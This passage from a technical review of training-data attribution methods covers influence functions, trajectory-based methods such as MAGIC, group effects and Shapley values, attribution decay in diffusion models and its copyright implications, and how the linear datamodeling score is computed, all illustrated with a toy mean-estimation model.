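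Another derivation in the same paper treats the trained model as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution, where parameters with lower loss are more likely. When the distribution is concentrated near the lowest losses, the derivation shows that shifting each draw by the influence function is approximately the best way to imitate the effect of slightly changing a training example's weight.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, also work with a distribution of models. They replace the single trained model with averages over nearby ones, which avoids inverting the Hessian. For a Boltzmann distribution, the effect of a small change in weight is a covariance, so the first-order estimate of removing an example is

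estimated effect = (β/n) × covariance of the behaviour on the query and the loss on the example

where β controls how tightly the distribution concentrates on low losses. One can estimate this by sampling many slightly different copies of the model and checking whether the two quantities rise and fall together. For removing the 10 from the converged toy model, the formula gives a change of −1.5 in the answer, the same as the influence function. In a network, flat directions no longer cause a division by zero, but someone still has to decide how far the sampled models may stray. Kreer and colleagues list the choice of such settings as an open problem. They also give the method's present scale as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data.

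### Methods that follow the training run

Exact unrolled differentiation requires the parameters and Hessian at every step, which is a lot to store or recompute. Before 2024, its largest known use was on a model with about 300,000 parameters. Later methods either simplify the calculation or do it exactly with fewer computing resources.

#### TracIn and SOURCE

TracIn adds up how much each update from a training example changed the query's measured behaviour at the time. The practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and multiplies the example's gradient by the query's gradient at each one. It needs no Hessian, so it takes little computation, but it ignores how later training alters the effect of an earlier update.

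For the toy model stopped after three steps, TracIn's sum over every step shows the 1 lowering the answer by 0.25, close to the true 0.28. After 100 steps, the sum reaches 36.5, although training to convergence without the 1 raises the answer by only 1. The 1 keeps lowering the answer and the other numbers keep raising it again, but TracIn's sum for the 1 includes only the decreases. The ranking of examples can still be useful, as in the tests on wrong labels, but the total does not estimate the effect of removing an example.

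SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps an approximate version of the recovery. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature σ, it replaces the 1/σ of the influence function with

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

where K is the number of steps in the segment. If the direction is steep, this is close to 1/σ, because training has had time to settle. If the direction is nearly flat, it is close to ηK, which is as far as the model could have moved in the time available. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the inverse curvatures are 0.1 and 10. With ηK = 10, SOURCE uses 0.1 and 6.3. With only one segment, the result is much like an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), so the training run determines a setting that researchers otherwise have to choose by hand.

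SOURCE can also estimate the effect of data from an early stage of training, by calculating the effect at the end of that stage and then how much of it remains after the later stages. With the six checkpoints used in the experiments, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation of the Hessian. Bae and colleagues report that it predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods in models of up to 120 million parameters. The advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or that had been trained in several stages. They also found that accurate estimates of curvature mattered, which is a reason not to leave out the Hessian.

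#### Matching the optimiser

A method that follows every step of a training run can still use the wrong update rule. Most formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared it with the usual formula. They measured the true effect of an example by leaving it out of one update and repeating the rest of the run.

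| Model and data | Learning rate | Rank correlation, usual formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

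Using the right optimiser helped in every case, sometimes by a factor of two or more. The learning rate, which sets the step size, also mattered a great deal, and with large steps even the correct formula predicted little.

#### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's measured behaviour with respect to the weight of every training example. It starts from the query's gradient on the finished model and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it reloads the model and its batch, records how the batch's examples affected the result, and passes the remaining sensitivity back to the previous step. It recomputes some versions of the model from others, so it doesn't need to keep them all in memory.

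The result applies to one training run, with its initial parameters and data order fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained with everything else unchanged, and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS). With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing method they compared scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and no better than chance on Gemma-2B.

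For one query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. TRAK and EK-FAC needed more than this on CIFAR-10, but they can reuse most of their computation for further queries, while MAGIC has to go back through the whole training run each time. MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, meaning that a slight change in the data weights must not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and can take some work to adapt. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

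#### Sharing the work between queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to handle many queries with less computation. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute the effects of all training examples on a weighted combination of queries as easily as on one query. The method makes a limited number of these passes and estimates each query's scores from the results. Each backward pass requires a forward pass to determine how much each query contributed to it.

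They propose two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce all the scores, so queries with large scores dominate. SPELL weights every query equally, which suits the LDS better. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. The image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model was a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on short stories.

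| Method | Backward passes | LDS, image classifier | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Separate passes for 50 of the queries | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

SPELL makes better use of limited compute than the alternatives, but with a tenth of the passes it is less than half as accurate as MAGIC. An auditor with only a few important queries would do better to run MAGIC on each.

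### Which errors come from ignoring the run

MAGIC and influence functions are both first-order estimates, but in Quirke and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, MAGIC predicted the results of retraining far better than influence functions computed with EK-FAC. If the first-order approximation were the main problem, MAGIC would have done badly too. So for small random removals, most of the inaccuracy of influence functions seems to come from ignoring the actual training run and from errors in approximating the Hessian.

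The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC when tests hold the random seed fixed. Influence functions and TRAK ignore the order of the data, and researchers often use them to predict the average over many runs. MAGIC describes a single run, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested it against that run. They point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would estimate the expected effect, but this multiplies the computation required.

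Even with an exact derivative, predictions become less accurate as the change gets larger. In tests by Chen and colleagues, MAGIC's score on the image classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. On the fine-tuned language model, it stayed above 0.99. How much data can be removed before the predictions degrade therefore depends on the model and how it was trained.

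The same weakness appears in long training runs. Deng and colleagues found that the AdamW formula's errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after the model saw the example. For examples seen very near the end of training, the formula ranked those within each batch almost perfectly at every learning rate they tried. They also derived a second formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. For small networks on MNIST, these estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual errors. A developer could use them to discard the least reliable scores.

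In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The test problems required the model to add and then multiply, but the training data contained only single operations and problems in the reverse order. They scored each block of 512 tokens and checked the scores by removing blocks and retraining.

The calculation broke down for a full run of an 86-million-parameter model. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step that MAGIC went back, and the run had 30,518 steps. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far above the maximum of about 10³⁸ in the common 32-bit format. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. When Lee and colleagues capped the derivative as it grew, all the scores became finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Both figures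 are imprecise because each rests on just 12 retrained models. Another possible remedy, stronger damping in the optimiser, stopped the model from learning the task.

Better numerical precision would prevent the overflow but wouldn't make such a derivative useful. Removing a block can't change the loss by anything like 10⁵³, so a derivative that large can describe only the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. Over a long training run, an exact derivative can therefore be further from the effect of removal than a cruder estimate that stays bounded.

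Short stretches of training worked much better. On a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues attributed four stretches of 100 steps, the first before the model could solve any of the test problems and the last when it solved most of them. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint gave scores near zero on the same retraining tests. With the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 for a stretch of 400 steps, although Lee and colleagues had also changed the batch size.

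These accurate scores were still specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09. A developer could trust a score to describe a block's effect in those 100 steps, but it would be almost no use for predicting whether the block would matter in another run.

### What an exact derivative leaves out

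Some patterns recurred between runs. Blocks of worked examples, which set out each step of a calculation, were more than twice as common among the 5% most helpful and the 5% most harmful blocks as in the data overall. The same was true of simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176". The helpful and harmful effects largely cancelled out, so the average score of a worked example was close to zero.

That average does not show what happens without any worked examples. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model from the point where it had begun to solve the test problems, leaving out one kind of arithmetic data in each run.

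| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Spoken-style instructions | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Simple facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The derivative measures the effect of giving one block slightly less weight while keeping all the others. Removing every worked example is a much larger change, and it leaves no other worked examples from which the model could learn the same thing. Ranking the four kinds of data by their share of the extreme scores gave the same order as these results. With only four kinds, however, a random ordering would match one time in 24.

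We also can't tell from a score how an example had its effect inside the model. The worked examples used the same layout as the test problems, so they may have taught the model to combine operations, or mainly to recognise the layout and write its answer in the right place. Either could produce the same change in loss. Training on the same calculations in a different layout or examining which parts of the network changed would help to distinguish these explanations, but calculating the derivative of the loss more accurately would not.

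## Groups and redundancy: when examples matter only together

Removing a group of training examples can have a much larger effect than its members' scores suggest, as happened with the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Most attribution methods give each example one score, so estimating a group's effect requires adding up its members' scores. This assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the effects of removing each member separately.

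Adding a second 10 to the toy data breaks additivity. The model now learns the mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, which is 5.2.

| Removed | New answer | True change | Sum of exact single effects | Sum of first-order estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 | 4 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.96 |
| Both 10s | 2 | −3.2 | −2.4 | −1.92 |

The first-order estimates have two errors. Each one underestimates the effect of removing its own 10, because it ignores that the removal also takes away a fifth of the curvature, and each assumes that the other 10 stays in the data. Exact leave-one-out effects correct only the first error. Removing a 10 changes the answer by −1.2 when the other 10 is still in the data, but by −2, from 4 to 2, when the other has already been removed.

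Leave-one-out fails completely if the measured behaviour is whether the answer exceeds 3.5. The answer exceeds 3.5 on the full data and still does if we remove any one of the five numbers, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. But if we remove both 10s, the answer falls to 2, so the outcome depends on the two 10s together.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value credits an example with what it adds on average when the examples join the training set one at a time:

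Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [ B(examples before i, plus i) − B(examples before i) ]

where B is the measured behaviour after training on the examples in brackets. Suppose that the 1, 2 and 3 are always in the data and only the 10s join. Whichever 10 comes first lifts the answer from 2 to 4, past the threshold of 3.5, and the other then makes no difference to whether the answer exceeds it. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. If we measure the answer itself, the first 10 adds 2 and the second adds 1.2, which averages to 1.6 each. The two shares sum to 3.2, the full effect of removing both.

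With only 20 examples, an exact calculation already needs more than a million training runs, one for every subset of the data.

A developer can't tell from a half share of the credit what would happen if one of the 10s were missing. If the threshold rises from 3.5 to 4.5, the answer exceeds it only when both 10s are present. Now only the second 10 to join changes the outcome, so each again gets half the credit. Removing one 10 now changes the outcome, which it didn't at the lower threshold, but the Shapley values are the same.

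The shares also depend on what we hold fixed. If we add all five numbers one at a time, starting from an answer of 0, each 10 gets 3.54 of the final 5.2, while the 3, 2 and 1 get −0.11, −0.63 and −1.15. A royalty scheme based on these shares would have to charge the owners of the small numbers or adopt another rule for negative shares.

Shapley values can't distinguish an original from a copy either. Before the second 10 was added, the first had all the credit for lifting the answer above 3.5. If the second is a copy of the first, it still gets half the credit. In the earlier example, where fifty websites copied a newspaper's scoop, the newspaper would get one fifty-first of the credit if any one version was enough to teach the model the story.

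### Sums that rank groups well

Additive scores often work better on real data than the toy example suggests. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and photographs. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, they mostly grouped examples that had something in common, such as a feature value, a class or a strong influence on the same query.

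Summed influence scores ranked groups of training examples well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the predicted and actual effects of removing each group. This was despite the expectation that there would be clusters in which removing one example would change little but removing all of them would change a lot. The predicted effects were often far from the actual ones in size, and usually too small. Some of the agreement in ranking probably arose because the groups varied a hundredfold in size, and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects.

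A special case helps to explain the pattern. If a group consists of k copies of one example with leverage h, the corrected shift is approximately

estimated shift / (1 − kh)

For the two 10s this gives −1.92 / (1 − 2/5) = −3.2, the exact answer. The correction is large when the group supplies most of the curvature in its direction, so that few similar examples remain. If the correction is about the same for every group, the sums are all too small by about the same factor, and the groups are still ranked correctly. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the correction varied so much that the ranking was wrong, and others in which the estimate had the wrong sign. They could not explain why the estimates worked better on real datasets, and they left open whether the same would be true for neural networks.

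The scores can also be applied to groups that arise naturally. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers, the predicted and actual effects of removing a worker's contributions had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, so paying by volume would not have rewarded workers for their effect on the model.

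When the estimated effects of removing individual examples add up to a small number, the examples may barely affect the model, or they may have large effects that nearly cancel. In the toy data, the first-order estimates for removing the 1 and one of the 10s are +0.84 and −0.96, which add up to −0.12.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (*Groups Don't Move as One*, 2026) measured how much the scores within a group vary. They removed random groups from the training data of a logistic regression model and two neural networks. Groups with more varied scores tended to have larger prediction errors, so a user could treat a wide spread as a sign that the sum is unreliable. They then split each group into two clusters and adjusted the weight of each cluster's contribution. R² measures how closely the predicted sizes match the actual ones. For logistic regression on photographs of dogs and fish, with 30% of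 the data removed, the median R² was 0.891 with one adjustment for the whole group and 0.945 with one for each cluster.

These comparisons used the proximal Bregman response function, not retraining, as the reference, so they don't extend Koh and colleagues' result to neural networks.

### Fitting scores to retrained models

Instead of adding up estimates for single examples, one can choose the scores so that their sums match what retrained models do. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. For each query they recorded every classifier's hard margin and fitted a formula:

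predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images included

The weights serve as attribution scores. The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, on the assumption that most training images have little to do with any given query.

In the toy data, suppose we always keep the 1, 2 and 3 and include each 10 in half of the runs. The model outputs 2 with neither 10, 4 with one and 5.2 with both. The best-fitting additive formula has a constant of 2.2 and a weight of 1.6 for each 10, so it predicts 2.2, 3.8 and 5.4. The formula gets the effect of removing both 10s exactly right, because in half of the runs used to fit each weight the other 10 was missing. For removing only one, it predicts a change of −1.6 instead of −1.2. So an additive formula can be accurate across many training sets even when leave-one-out effects don't add up.

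On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with the average margins of 100 retrained models. Ilyas and colleagues then ran a harder test, removing specific groups of 10 to 1,280 images, many chosen for their apparent importance to the query. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite photographs.

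With these predictions they searched for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make the model misclassify a query. For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough, and for a fifth, fewer than 40. Retraining confirmed that the chosen groups were large enough to cause misclassification for more than 90% of the 300. The best of the other selection methods they tried, which included influence functions and TracIn, needed more than 600 training images per query to flip a fifth of the predictions. Smaller groups may exist, since checking every possible group is infeasible. A prediction can therefore depend on a small, identifiable part of the data even if no single image decides it.

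The size of the random subsets affects which groups the weights reveal. In one case, weights fitted using subsets of a tenth of the data identified a set of near-duplicates of the query that weights fitted using halves missed. This may be because a near-duplicate can matter only when the others are absent. If there are ten near-duplicates, the other nine are all absent from about 39% of the random tenths that include a given one, but from only 0.2% of the random halves that include it. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that smaller subsets are generally better for finding relationships that involve larger groups of images.

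Datamodels describe what a training procedure tends to produce, not what one finished model would have done. They also take a lot of computation. The runs on halves of CIFAR-10 would take about a week at the reported speed of 40,000 small classifiers a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, and nobody could train that many large language models.

### Finding the most influential group

Finding the group with the largest effect is harder than predicting the effect of a given group, because there are too many possible groups to test them all. The usual shortcut is to score every example once and take those with the highest scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can miss the most influential group in linear regression, even when each score is exactly that example's individual effect.

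One cause is amplification. Removing c identical copies of an example with leverage h has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For the two 10s this is 2 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 2.67, which is the ratio of 3.2 to 1.2. It grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage approaches 1. A cluster of similar examples with modest scores can therefore matter more than a group of examples with higher ones.

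Removing two examples can also have less effect than removing only the stronger of them, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. The toy model shows a similar reversal if we measure the loss against a target of 4. The loss starts at 1.44, and removing either 10 reduces it to zero. Removing both changes the answer to 2 and raises the loss to 4. A developer who deleted the two examples that looked most harmful would therefore make the model worse on this query.

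An adaptive search removes the most influential example, retrains, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. Hu and colleagues prove that this solves the cancellation problem for pairs, provided the most influential single example belongs to the best pair. The search also found more influential groups than one-pass scoring at every size they tried, on tasks of predicting concrete strength and classifying waveforms and handwritten digits. But it has to train a new model at each step, and it can't undo a bad first choice. Amplification can cause a bad first choice by making the best group a cluster in which no member stands out. With the toy model's threshold of 3.5, every example scores zero at the start, so the search has no basis for a first choice. Measuring the answer itself would rank the 10s highest.

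Redundancy also causes problems when choosing training data. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, small networks trained on the images with the best first-order scores did worse than networks trained on a random selection. The selected sets left out whole classes. Each image had looked useful on its own, but its score did not depend on which other images were already in the set.

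Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, propose scoring a group by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it. Their search picks one example at a time, based on how much uncertainty remains after those already chosen. A near-duplicate of an earlier choice therefore adds little, which makes the list of examples more varied. But once the network is trained, the score depends on each example's input and not its label, and it has no sign. It can identify which examples inform a prediction, but not whether they push it towards the right answer.

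### Images that no single source changes

Redundancy may be normal in large training sets. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. For each generated image, they measured how much it would change if the model had never seen one unit of its training data. A unit could be a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist.

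Retraining without each unit in turn would take one model per unit. Dai and Gifford instead build each generator as an ensemble, a set of separately trained diffusion models whose outputs they average at every step. To find out what the generator would have made without a certain artist's work, they switch off every model trained on it and generate the image again from the same noise with the remaining models.

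This works because every unit has its own code of ones and zeros that determines which members train on it. All codes have the same number of ones. Suppose there are four members, and two artists have the codes 1100 and 1010. Switching off the first two members removes the first artist completely, but the third member has still trained on the second artist's work. The number of codes grows quickly with the number of members. Most of the ensembles in an earlier version of Dai and Gifford's *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) had 22 members, enough for as many as 705,432 units.

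The removal is exact, but it also affects other units. If it takes out half of the ensemble's members, many other units lose some of the members that trained on them. The ensembles still generated images of about the same measured quality as single diffusion models trained on the same data, apart from some blurriness when data was scarce.

#### The counterfactual radius

The counterfactual radius of a generated image is the largest change to it that removing any one unit can cause. If the radius is small, no single unit matters much. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public datasets, and measured the radius for 25 to 100 generated images from each ensemble. They measured change both in pixels and with a model that compares image content.

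The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, so each doubling of the data shrank the radius by about the same proportion. The power law accounted for 85% of the variation in the pixel measure and 59% in the content measure. The radius also fell when the units were people or artists. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay and tested several alternative explanations.

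| Test | Training images | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch without each image | 256 and 1,024 | Switching off members causes the result |
| Always remove one of 96 equal units | 256 to 8,192 | Each unit is a smaller share of the data |
| Same number of passes through the data | 10,627 and 162,770 | The model sees each image fewer times |
| Generate from text prompts | 712 to 162,770 | The result holds only without prompts |

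The radius fell in every test. The retraining test required training 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, one for each of the 1,280 images left out and one for each full dataset. The images were handwritten digits, and the radius also fell when Dai and Gifford repeated the test with images of clothing. These results are the best evidence that the decay isn't limited to ensembles, although both datasets contain only small, simple images.

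The test with 96 units is the most informative about redundancy. Each removal takes about 1% of the data, which is two or three images from the smallest set and about 85 from the largest. The larger removals still changed the output less, so the remaining images must have been able to make up for the missing ones. But the groups were random, and removing 85 digits of one unusual shape could have a very different effect. Ilyas and colleagues similarly found that removing a few hundred well-chosen photographs could flip a classifier's prediction.

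#### False attribution by similarity

Dai and Gifford also tested the practice of attributing a generated image to the most similar training image. If an attribution is correct, they reason, removing the training image should change the output enough that the two no longer match. The false attribution rate is

share of matches that survive removing the matched unit / share that survive removing a random other unit

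The denominator allows for matches that would change anyway. If 60% survive the first removal and 80% the second, the rate is 75%.

The rate rose with the amount of training data, almost steadily in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing. In one case, a generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture that most resembled an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones. It produced nearly the same picture with all of Jones's work removed. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image closest to *Man in Prayer*, possibly by Robert Campin, and that image changed substantially when Campin's work was removed.

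#### When nothing changes at all

When pixels can take any value, removing a training unit practically always changes the generated image at least slightly. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of 3,731 generated samples, 14 (0.4%) had a radius of zero, meaning that removing any single training unit left every pixel the same. This proves that such outputs exist, but they were rare. The claim that outputs are "often" unattributable relies on counting small changes as negligible, so it depends on the threshold chosen.

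### From "no change" to "not responsible"

Dai and Gifford's argument has four steps:

1. An output is attributable to a unit of training data only if the model would have produced a different output without that unit, all else being equal.
2. With enough training data, removing any one unit often makes almost no difference to the output.
3. Many outputs of such models are therefore not attributable to any one unit.
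4. Commercial image generators train on up to about a billion images, so attributing their outputs to single images, people or artists is practically impossible.

The experiments support the second step well as a trend. The fourth step extends that trend to datasets about 6,000 times larger than the largest one tested. This extension is plausible, but the two series of ensembles decayed at different rates, so the rate of decay on commercial data is unknown.

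Philosophers of causation have long known that the definition in the first step handles some cases badly. Mueller (2024) discusses these cases in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, in connection with finding which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If either person had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the test of removing one cause at a time, neither throw broke it. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

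The two 10s are the same kind of case when the measured behaviour is whether the answer exceeds 3.5. It would be odd to conclude that neither is responsible, since nothing else in the data could raise the answer that far. Dai and Gifford cite David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation for their definition, but Mueller notes that Lewis later wrote that counterfactual dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation.

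Training can also resemble preemption, a related case in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it. If a model trains on two copies of a document, it may learn the content from the first and have little left to learn from the second. Although the model learned the content from the first copy, removing that copy changes nothing in the end, because the model then learns the content from the second.

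One reply is that the counterfactual radius measures the amount of change, so a partial cause should leave some trace. Mueller makes a similar point about networks, where several causes usually contribute to an effect and each has a measurable share. In the toy model, removing one of the two 10s changes the answer by 1.2. But the trace can be very small. With a hundred 10s alongside the 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 9.77. Removing one 10 changes it by about 0.002, while removing them all changes it by 7.77. Under any practical threshold, each 10 considered separately would count as making "almost no difference".

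This objection doesn't apply to Dai and Gifford's conclusion as they state it. They restrict it to single units and say that their results don't rule out attribution to larger groups. They also concede that one could always attribute an image to the whole training set. The objection does apply to anyone who infers from "no one artist was necessary" that "the artists contributed nothing". Testing the second claim would require removing groups of related works, such as every painting in a certain style, and the 2024 version lists the lack of such joint removals as a limitation.

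To explain their findings, they conjecture that the features a model learns are spread redundantly across its training data. If so, removing duplicates, which researchers usually expect to reduce copying, could also make outputs easier to attribute.

The trend also has exceptions. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which generators trained on around a billion images produced near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of about one in a million. An average radius can't rule out such a copy in a particular case. With an ensemble, however, a company could measure each image's radius and release only images whose radius is below a chosen limit.

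### What follows for copyright

Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", a key element in showing copyright infringement. They warn that a company could use this to get around artists' copyright protection by training on enough work. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford describes the models as creative and says the findings raise questions about fair use and how to compensate authors. He also argues that companies should change their models so they can show their outputs are not derivative of particular people or works.

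Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann draws a different lesson in the same article. Reliable attribution would have shown whether a resemblance to a protected work came from copying or coincidence. If attribution fails for the models that matter, he says, courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying. On this view, the finding leaves the legal question open.

Grimmelmann's reading seems safer. Access ordinarily concerns whether the alleged copier had the opportunity to see a work, and a record of the training data can show that directly. The source that Dai and Gifford cite on access is a guide to clean-room procedures, in which engineers who have never seen a competitor's product develop their own. A generator with an artist's work removed is something like a clean room, but the generator the company released did train on the work. The comparison also requires that no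 copies remain. If other people's reposts or close imitations stay in the training set, an image that doesn't change when the artist's work is removed may still depend on what the artist made.

The results don't help much with payment either. If every artist's individual effect is close to zero, paying by leave-one-out effect would give almost nothing to anyone, even if the model would be worthless without their combined work. Shapley values would divide the value of the combined work among the artists, but somebody would still have to decide what that value is and which works count as copies.

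### Whether the same holds for language models

Dai and Gifford expect attribution decay in other kinds of model because they think redundancy is a property of the data, not the model. MIT calls the case of large language models an open question. The existing evidence is suggestive but indirect. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025), which tested attribution on two Pythia language models, says that each example's contribution shrinks as the dataset grows. Its experiments used at most 10,700 training texts and did not measure how the contribution changes with scale.

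Style may be especially hard to trace to one source. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tests a method by training a model for one more step on the examples it ranks highest, then measuring how much more likely a given passage becomes. For passages chosen for their style, the method pulled ahead of a rival as the number of examples grew. The paper interprets this to mean that stylistic influence usually comes from many texts rather than one. This fits the idea of redundancy, but one extra training step can't show what a model would have written without those texts.

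*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* varies the redundancy of the training data while keeping the training procedure fixed, and finds that attribution methods do worse as redundancy increases. This could mean that individual documents matter less, or that they still matter but the methods fail to find them. Removing documents and retraining would distinguish these explanations, but when Li and colleagues did this for GPT-2 in the LoRIF experiment, they used only 1,024 passages. No comparable set of results covers a wide range of dataset sizes.

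A closer equivalent of Dai and Gifford's test would generate text twice with the same random choices, once from the full model and once from a model that never saw a given document. Because text consists of separate tokens, the two outputs could be identical, and for common knowledge they probably would be, since thousands of pages could teach a model that Paris is the capital of France. A long quotation from a rare document would be a better test of whether decay has exceptions, because the model may have had no other page to learn it from.

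## How attribution methods are tested and what each test shows

Researchers test attribution scores in two main ways. One is to retrain models on altered data and compare the results with what the scores predicted. The other is to check whether the scores identify examples already known to be mislabelled, harmful or relevant. A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### The linear datamodeling score

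The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which earlier sections used as a measure of accuracy, tests whether summed attribution scores predict how models behave after training on random parts of the data. Researchers draw M random subsets of the same size, train models on each, and record the measured behaviour B on a query q. They also add up the attribution scores τ of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

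LDS(q) = Spearman correlation, over the M subsets S, between E[B(q; S)] and Σ τ(i, q) for all i in S

E is the average over random seeds. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (M(M² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Researchers usually report the average over many queries.

The toy model learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which form six subsets of two numbers. The influence function estimates that removing 1, 2, 3 or 10 alone changes the model's answer by +0.75, +0.5, +0.25 or −1.5 respectively, so the scores for including them have the opposite signs.

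| Numbers kept | Sum of scores | Predicted answer | True answer | Rank by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.00 | 3.00 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.75 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 and 10 | +0.75 | 4.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 2 and 10 | +1.00 | 5.00 | 6.0 | 5 |
| 3 and 10 | +1.25 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 6 |

The rankings are identical, so the LDS is 1. But each predicted change from the full model's answer of 4 is half the true change, and the predicted effect of removing just the 10 is −1.5 instead of −2, a quarter too small. Multiplying every score by the same positive number would leave the LDS unchanged, so even a perfect LDS doesn't show whether the scores are the right size. It would support using the scores to choose between two sets of training data, but not to set payments.

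A few influential examples can also dominate the LDS. A method that gave the 10 a score of 1 and the other numbers zero would have an LDS of 0.88 here. If a method scored the 10 correctly but swapped the scores of the 1 and the 3, its LDS would still be 0.54. One bad score can lower the LDS sharply. If the 3 had a score of −10 instead of −0.25, the LDS would drop to 0.37, although the 10 would still rank first. Wang and colleagues point out that tests which remove only the top-ranked examples are less sensitive to such outliers.

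#### Cost and noise

In each experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 10 to 100 models on each of 100 random halves of the data, for a total of 1,000 to 10,000 models. The same models can be reused to test any number of attribution methods and queries. Training that many models is rarely practical for image generators. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) estimates that training one minimally useful text-to-image model takes about eight GPU-days, and an LDS test often needs 64 or more models, which would take over 500 GPU-days.

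Using fewer seeds lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. Suppose changing the seed causes as much variation in the measured behaviour as changing the subset. Perfect scores would then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the results if one model is trained per subset, and 0.95 if ten are. LDS values from experiments with different amounts of noise are therefore hard to compare.

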